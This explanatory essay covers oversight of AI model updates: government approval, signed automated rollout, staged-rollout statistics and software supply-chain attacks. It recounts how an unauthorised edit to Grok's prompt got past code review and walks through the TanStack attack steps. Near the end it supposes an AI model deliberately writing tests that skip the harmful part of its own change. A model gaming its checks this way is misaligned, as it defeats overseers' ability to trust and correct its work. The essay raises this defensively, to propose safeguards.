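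Companies also can't predict when the government might do this again. Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, whose detailed terms are unpublished. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no notice, hearing or appeal. A company in that position has a reason to make its classifiers stricter than the risk justifies, because wrongly blocking a request would hurt it much less than another suspension.

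### Does the voluntary framework cover updates?

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for new models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers ask the government whether a model "under development" is powerful enough to count as a covered frontier model. They can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

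The order doesn't mention updates to models that are already in use. A developer could perhaps treat a new set of weights as a model under development, but the phrase would hardly fit a system prompt edit or a retrained classifier. The framework that agencies wrote under the order might settle the matter, but the public record doesn't show whether it covers updates. The agencies finished it in early August without publishing it, and the capability threshold is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). After companies met officials to review the document, Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to release it.

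Anthropic's commitments address updates more directly. It promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing, but it didn't promise to delay deploying them until the tests are finished. If Anthropic deploys first and shares afterwards, the arrangement resembles FedRAMP's notice for adaptive changes, and the government's tests don't lengthen the exposure window.

It is debatable how voluntary the framework is. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at [its] disposal" if they don't follow the order's process. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing. If that is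 right, developers need approval to launch a model but cannot read the rules for getting it.

### Companies don't bear all the harm

The best argument for outside approval is that a company gains from shipping a product but other people suffer much of the harm if it goes wrong. The company's estimate of B, the harm from a bad change, may be accurate for its own losses but far too low for society as a whole.

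Suppose a ten-day review of a new feature would prevent 50 units of harm on average, 10 of which would fall on the company. Each day of delay costs the company 3 units in lost sales and costs nobody else anything. The review is worth having, because it prevents 50 units of harm at a cost of 30. But the company would lose 30 units in sales to avoid only 10 units of harm to itself, so it skips the review.

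Lawsuits and lost customers narrow this gap when people can see the harm and trace it to a product. OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, without a regulator's order, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that annoyed many of its customers. The gap is wider for harms that are hard to trace, such as a cyberattack that a model helped plan.

For fixes, the same argument leads to a different policy. A company that doesn't bear all the harm from an open flaw will also underestimate h, the harm per day of waiting. Suppose a flaw does 4 units of harm a day, and spending 60 units on extra engineers would fix it 30 days sooner. Society would avoid 120 units of harm, but a company that bears a fifth of the harm would avoid only 24, so it won't spend the money. Requiring outside approval for the fix would lengthen the delay. A deadline, like the ones CISA sets for federal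 agencies, corrects the company's incentive without adding an approval queue.

Safety classifiers need both outside approval for some changes and deadlines for others. A company loses business when it tightens a classifier and regains some when it loosens one, while people outside the company bear much of the harm from misuse. Outside approval is therefore most useful before a company loosens protection against catastrophic misuse. When someone has found a serious bypass, a deadline for fixing it is more useful.

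Regulators have distorted incentives too. An official who approves a harmful change can expect blame, but people harmed by a delay may never learn that a fix was waiting. FedRAMP's complaint about single agencies is an example, since an agency that held up a change didn't suffer the harm this caused other agencies using the same service.

Governments can also use approval for political ends. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. It still accepts that the government may need a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic likewise supports a power to block unsafe deployments, provided the government follows a transparent process set out in law.

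### How far approving the procedure helps

Approving a procedure in advance deals with part of the incentive problem, because the company has to agree to the tests and pass marks before it knows the results. OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease because the other results looked good. It could not have done so under a binding plan that delayed a launch until staff resolved testers' objections.

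But a plan works only if it includes the right tests. None of OpenAI's checks measured sycophancy, so a plan that listed only those checks would have let the same update through. Approving each update separately might not have helped either, since the regulator would have seen the same good scores. An outside body catches more problems mainly when it has something the company lacks, such as its own tests, experts in a neglected subject, or reports from other companies.

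The company also has to follow the plan honestly. Under FedRAMP's rules, the provider classifies its own changes, and it can avoid a six-week notice period by labeling a transformative change as adaptive. FedRAMP can ask for the records behind that decision. If a wrong label is worth 20 units to a provider and FedRAMP checks one change in ten, the penalty has to exceed 200 units to deter mislabeling. A return to advance approval for every significant change could be a large enough penalty for a provider that updates its service often.

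Regulators could adapt the FDA's three-part plan to safety classifiers. The description would cover retraining a classifier or lowering its threshold after a confirmed bypass. The methods section would require testing each update on new versions of the attack and on harmless requests about the same subject. The impact assessment would set a maximum rate of wrong refusals for each subject. Engineers could deploy any update that met these limits without waiting for the regulator, but would need separate approval to loosen protection against biological weapons.

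Such a plan could cover bypasses that nobody has discovered yet, because the regulator would approve a way of responding instead of a list of attacks. It would work less well for new model weights, which may behave differently on subjects the agreed tests don't cover. A regulator would have more reason to review each new set of weights before launch.

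## Signed automated rollout: how it works and where it fails

When a company or regulator approves a procedure in advance, the procedure protects users only if staff can't skip it. In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review process for changes to the system prompt of its Grok chatbot. This was one of three incidents that year in which a bad change to Grok's instructions reached the public.

### Three bad changes to Grok

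In February 2025, Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore all sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users found the instruction because they could read the prompt, and xAI removed it. Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system worked.

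At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, including a picture of a dog, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had circumvented its code review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to stop employees editing prompts without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not explain how the edit had got past review.

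The July incident began at about 11 pm on 7 July, when xAI updated separate code that feeds into Grok. The update brought old instructions back into use. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

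An approval gate proves that someone with authority accepted a change, and it gives that person a chance to judge whether the change is good. Nobody with authority had accepted the February and May edits to Grok's prompt. If xAI's servers had refused any prompt without a reviewer's signature, the person behind each edit would have needed a colleague's help. But xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised, and a reviewer could have given it a valid signature in good faith. To find the fault, someone had to run the updated Grok on ordinary posts and read its replies.

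Signed automated rollout deploys changes without a human decision on each one, provided they carry valid cryptographic signatures and pass set checks. The signatures prove that a change was authorised, while tests and a staged rollout replace human judgement of the change itself. To sign a file, a person or program uses a secret private key to compute a short code from it. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly that file, because altering even one character makes the check fail.

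### One classifier update, step by step

Suppose engineers retrain a safety classifier to close a bypass. The training code, the examples and the settings go into a build system, which produces a file of weights. The build system records these inputs and a hash, a short fingerprint of the finished file. Engineers call this record provenance.

SLSA, an industry standard for protecting software on its way from author to user, covers this step in its Build track, which has three levels. Level 1 requires a provenance record, and Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to sign it, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened platform, which also protects against tampering during the build. For a classifier, provenance can show which training examples the engineers used, but not whether an attacker planted some of them.

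The next step is signing. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) describes a process in which the build system, the vulnerability scanner and the quality testers each sign a finished program. An attacker who takes over the scanner still lacks the other signatures. For the classifier, the company could require signatures from the build system and the evaluation system. The evaluation system would sign only if the update blocks new versions of the attack and doesn't refuse too many harmless questions.

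OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, publishes a tool for signing model weights. A user can then verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created (Google, 2025). The tool works with models of any format and size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). It can use Sigstore, a free signing service, so engineers don't have to guard a private key for years. The signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that expires within minutes.

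Sigstore also enters each signature in a public log that nobody can secretly rewrite. If the classifier team finds an entry under its identity that none of its members made, it knows that someone has misused that identity. The log needs only the file's hash, so it doesn't reveal how the classifier works. A company can keep an internal log instead, but outsiders then have to trust the company not to alter it.

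xAI went further by publishing its prompts, which lets the public read the text of each change. Publishing a classifier this way would be riskier, because attackers could study it. A chatbot's answers also depend on more than its published prompts. The Decoder reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed.

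The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing updates, protects the signed file on its way to the servers that will run it. An attacker who can't forge a signature might still send servers an old classifier whose signature is valid, which would reopen the bypass. Under the framework, a server rejects any list of current files that has a lower version number than the last one it accepted. The lists also expire, so a server can tell when someone is withholding updates from it. To roll back, the operator signs a new, higher-numbered list that points to the old file.

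Before the classifier starts, a program checks its signatures against a written policy. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the company does this on Borg, the system that runs its services. When someone submits a program, Borg checks it against the service's policy. If the program fails, Borg withholds the credentials it needs to run, even if the person who submitted it has permission to deploy. Settings go through the same review as code, so an engineer can't change one by hand at the last moment. xAI needed a similar block on unreviewed prompt changes in May.

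Google starts more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week, or about 6,600 a second, which is too many for people to approve individually. But its default policy still requires an engineer other than the author to have reviewed the code, and only the proof of that review is automated. A company that wanted to release classifier updates without a reviewer would have to accept the evaluation system's signature in place of a person's. Google also says that human review before deployment doesn't suit some work, notably iterative development of machine learning code. It uses other controls for that work but doesn't describe them.

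The last step, which none of the signing tools covers, is a staged rollout of the new classifier, starting with perhaps 5% of traffic. If a measure such as refusals, errors or response time passes its limit, the system halts the rollout and returns everyone to the old version without waiting for a person.

### Which AI companies report using these tools

Google has the most complete published system, although its description dates from May 2024. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that two sites where people download models, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, also use model signing. NVIDIA gives users commands for checking a downloaded model against the company's public certificate. Signing protects people who run the models themselves, but it doesn't show how either company updates the models it hosts.

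Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reports that two people must authorise access to model weights, that the company has improved its procedures for managing changes, and that staff computers run only approved programs. OpenAI signs its desktop apps, and in spring 2026 it began installing software that checks the provenance of outside packages. OpenSSF thanks contributors from Meta, Microsoft and IBM for work on model signing, but this doesn't show that those companies use the tools on their own models.

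None of these accounts describes an AI company sending prompt or classifier updates through the whole sequence, so most of the evidence about how the sequence fails comes from ordinary software.

### What a staged rollout can detect

A staged rollout can detect a crash from a handful of requests, but a small rise in bad answers takes far more. To compare the shares of bad answers in two groups of equal size, statisticians use this formula for the number of conversations needed in each:

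n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of bad answers from the old version and p₂ the share from the new one. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance: when the two shares are equal, the test still reports a difference in one comparison out of twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ if it is real. For a rise from 1% to 1.2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.021756 / 0.000004, or about 42,600 conversations in each group. For a rise from 1 to 2 per 100,000, it gives about 2.35 million.

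The next table applies this to a service that handles a million conversations a day, sends 1% of them to the new version, and compares those with an equal number on the old one.

| Rise in bad answers | Conversations per group | Time needed | Extra bad answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 280 | 40 minutes | 11 |
| 1% to 1.2% | 42,600 | 4.3 days | 85 |
| 1 to 2 per 100,000 | 2.35 million | 235 days | 24 |

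A larger first stage speeds up detection without increasing the number of extra bad answers (the last column). If half of all traffic went to the new version, the rare fault would take 4.7 days to detect instead of 235, and it would still have caused about 24 extra bad answers by then. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the answers contain. If they help someone build a weapon, even one is too many, and a staged rollout is the wrong protection.

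The table also assumes that the operator recognises every bad answer and never flags a good one. In practice, another model usually grades the answers, and it makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, false flags far outnumber real faults, and the sample needed for the last row rises from 2.35 million to about 159 million conversations per group. Many conversations with one person also provide less information than the same number with different people, so the samples needed in practice are larger still.

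False alarms can also halt good fixes. In a two-sided test at 5% significance, a measurement has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a rise. An operator that halts an update when any of 20 unrelated measurements shows a rise would halt about 40% of harmless updates (1 − 0.975²⁰). Checking every hour and stopping at the first bad reading raises this rate, unless the operator uses a test designed for repeated checks. These halts count the same way in the added-risk formula as a reviewer's rejections of good changes.

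Even so, a short stage can beat a sign-off at catching gross faults. In the earlier invented example, attackers used a classifier bypass 100 times a day, and a faulty update would wrongly block 0.5% of a million daily requests. If the classifier normally refuses 0.05% of requests, the faulty update would raise that to 0.55%. Detecting the jump takes roughly 1,900 requests in each group, which 5% of traffic supplies in just under an hour. An hour's delay adds about 83 units of harm from the bypass. If one update in ten is faulty and the stage has an 80% chance of catching it, the stage prevents 0.1 × 0.8 × 6,000 = 480 units on average. On balance, the stage reduces harm by about 400 units, whereas waiting 12 hours for a reviewer increased it by 700.

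The stage has to be short, because a bypass still works on accounts that have the old classifier, and an attacker can keep opening accounts until one is assigned to it. An operator could avoid some of this delay by first running the new classifier silently on live requests, recording what it would have blocked while the old one kept making the decisions.

### Slow and unmeasured harms

More traffic doesn't help detect harm that appears after measurement ends. Suppose an update makes a chatbot slightly more possessive, and some users withdraw from their friends over the following month. A three-day stage would miss this, however many people it covers. To detect it, an operator would have to keep a small group on the old version for months and then compare them with users who got the update. That is reasonable for a new personality, but not for a security fix, because the group on the old version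 would remain vulnerable.

An operator can also miss a harm because the fault improves the operator's metrics. In OpenAI's A/B test, for example, users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. An automatic check for low user ratings would have let that update through faster than the people who hesitated over it.

Misuse is also hard to measure because few users may attempt it. If 100 of a service's million users do, a random 1% sample of users contains one of them on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. For this kind of harm, testers who deliberately attack the new version are more useful than a sample of ordinary traffic.

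### Valid signatures on malicious updates

SolarWinds sold software that many companies and government agencies used to manage their networks. Attackers broke into its build platform and installed an implant that inserted malicious code during each build, according to SLSA. SolarWinds then signed the results, so in 2020 its customers received a malicious update with a valid signature. Source code review would not have caught the malicious code, because it was added during the build. The code also lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation, longer than many staged rollouts last.

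One defence is for an independent party to build the program from the same source on separate computers and compare the resulting files. If they differ, something interfered with one of the builds. This is harder for AI models because two training runs on the same data often produce slightly different weights.

A more recent attack produced false confidence in provenance as well. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, an open-source project, on 11 May 2026:

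1. They proposed a change to the project, and an automated workflow ran their code with the project's own privileges.
2. Their code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the project's release process also drew on.
3. When the release process next ran, the planted code copied a temporary identity token from the computer's memory and used it to publish the packages.

The packages had valid signatures, and their provenance named the right project and workflow, so a customer who checked both would have accepted them. The provenance was also accurate about where the build took place. The packaging service's built-in provenance reaches only SLSA Level 2, though some reports described it as Level 3. A Level 3 platform has to keep one build from tampering with another's cache, which would have blocked the attack.

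The project's tests detected a problem and both release runs failed, but by then the attacker had already used the stolen token to publish the packages. An alarm for packages published by failed runs could have revealed the attack within minutes. An AI company should give its release process signing rights only after the tests pass.

The same wave of attacks threatened OpenAI's signing keys. On 31 March 2026, a malicious version of Axios, a popular programming library, ran inside the workflow that signs the company's Mac apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably did not obtain the signing certificate. OpenAI replaced it anyway, because a thief could have used it to pass off malware as ChatGPT.

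Six weeks later, the TanStack attack reached two OpenAI employees' computers, and through them code repositories that contained signing certificates for several platforms. After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun phasing in provenance checks and a waiting period for new packages, but the two computers did not have the new settings yet, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Like any other fix, a protection that is rolled out slowly leaves some machines exposed until it reaches them. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

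Revoking a stolen key involves a similar choice. If OpenAI had revoked its Mac certificates at once, Macs might have blocked new downloads and first launches of its real apps. Instead, it gave users about a month to update each time, and worked with Apple to stop anyone from getting new software approved under the old certificates. Macs block unapproved software by default, so stopping new approvals reduced the harm from each day of delay enough to make a month tolerable.

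### Faulty limits and tests written by the same AI

An automatic halt misses any problem that stays below its limit. If an operator halts a rollout when wrong refusals rise by 0.5 percentage points, an update that raises them by 0.4 points still goes to everyone. On a service with a million requests a day, that is 4,000 more wrong refusals daily. The check itself may also contain a mistake, as CrowdStrike's validator did before the outage of July 2024.

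Automation doesn't guarantee speed either. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers two attacks on packages in PyPI, the main public package index for Python. PyPI quarantined the malicious version of LiteLLM 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first report. For Telnyx, reports from trusted users triggered an automatic quarantine, but it took 1 hour and 57 minutes. Two cases can't show which method is usually faster, but a trigger that waits for enough reports will be slow whenever reports come in slowly.

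A newer danger arises when an AI model writes both a change and its tests, because the same misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose one change in ten is faulty, and tests by an independent author miss 20% of the faults. Then 2% of all changes are faulty but still pass and get a valid signature from the test system. If one model writes both, and half of its faults come from a misunderstanding that also affects its tests, the tests miss all of those faults and 20% of the rest. That is 60% of the faults, so 6% of all changes are faulty but still pass and get signed.

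That example assumes honest mistakes. A model could also deliberately write tests that avoid the harmful part of a change. A company can reduce both risks by having a different model or a person write some of the tests, keeping those tests hidden from the model that writes the code, and preventing that model from editing the limits or using the signing keys. When an agent needs to change a test, the company can treat that as a separate change with its own reviewer.

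### When waiting is the safer choice

Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, recounts the debate that followed a widely read blog post by William Woodruff in November 2025. Woodruff argued that developers should adopt waiting periods like Dependabot's to avoid malicious packages. He examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025 and found that eight were caught in less than a week. He estimated that waiting a week or two would reduce exposure by 80–90%. The true figure is probably lower, because his sample could include only attacks that somebody discovered.

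PyPI removed the malicious version of LiteLLM after 2 hours and 32 minutes, but people had already downloaded it more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all installations were fetching whatever version was newest. It now suggests waiting three days before installing a new release. That wait would also have kept the malicious Axios release out of OpenAI's signing workflow, because the community caught that release within hours. OpenAI named the lack of a minimum age for new packages as one of two configuration errors behind the incident.

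Toolmakers adopted the idea quickly. According to Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), five JavaScript package managers added a waiting period within six months. Across tools, the wait ranges from two hours for automatic extension updates in Microsoft's VS Code editor to a fixed 21 days for upgrades proposed by the security tool Snyk.

Many users seem to take the length of Dependabot's waiting period from their tools. Tanaka and colleagues found 75 cases in which projects had adopted the waiting period purely for security, and in 43 of them a warning from an automated checker had prompted the decision. One such checker, zizmor, flags any wait shorter than seven days by default, which may help explain why seven days is the most common choice.

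The main objection is that waiting also delays fixes. In *On dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) argues that users often can't tolerate delays to bug fixes and patches for known vulnerabilities. The added-risk formula shows when this matters. Suppose one update in 100,000 is malicious, installing it does 100,000 units of harm, and a week's wait avoids 80% of such attacks. The wait then prevents 0.8 units of harm per update. If the update is an ordinary one whose absence does 0.01 units of harm a day, a week's delay adds 0.07 units, much less than it prevents. If the update fixes a vulnerability that does 1 unit of harm a day, the delay adds 7 units, much more than it prevents.

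Exempting security fixes, as Dependabot does, avoids this delay. But readers discussing Brockmeier's article pointed out that an attacker could disguise a malicious release as an urgent fix, although others thought that filing a public vulnerability report would draw unwelcome attention to the release. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait automatically when the installed version has a published security warning. The exemption then depends on evidence about the old version, which is harder to fake than a label on the new one.

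The wait also has to start from a date that attackers can't manipulate. For GitHub Actions, the small programs that automate builds, Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying code instead of the release date. Nesbitt notes that a version written 100 days ago and released yesterday would pass a seven-day wait immediately.

Woodruff agreed with the free-rider essay that holding new packages at the central index would be better, but thought it would be hard to introduce now that developers expect instant publication.

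### Where people remain

Someone still has to write the policy. For a safety classifier, experts would decide which changes may go out automatically, which tests they must pass, and how far each measurement may move. Reviewers should take their time over these decisions, because a mistake in one limit affects every later update. A two-week review of the policy delays no updates, as long as the old policy stays in force meanwhile. By comparison, if a company makes 200 classifier updates a year, a two-day sign-off on each adds up to 400 days of waiting. At Google, changing a service's policy is a code change that needs review.

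People also have to hold the most powerful keys, which can replace all the others. If one person could use them alone, a single theft or betrayal could defeat the system. But requiring every holder's signature can make the keys unusable in an emergency. If each of three holders is independently reachable within an hour 90% of the time, the company could gather two signatures in that hour 97% of the time, but all three only 73% of the time.

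Exceptions also need a person's judgement. In an emergency, a Google developer can override the deployment check by submitting a written justification. The system records the code and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service, so others can examine the decision afterwards. A malicious insider could use the same override, but not without triggering these alerts. If staff need the override every week, the policy is probably too strict.

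After release, people look for the faults that nobody thought to measure, as Grok's users did in February 2025. In July, xAI's staff noticed the bad replies on the morning after the update and ran experiments to find which instructions had caused them. The company disabled the bot at about 3 pm. If the previous day's version was still available, an engineer on duty with permission to restore it could have stopped the antisemitic posts that morning, before anyone had identified the instructions that caused them.
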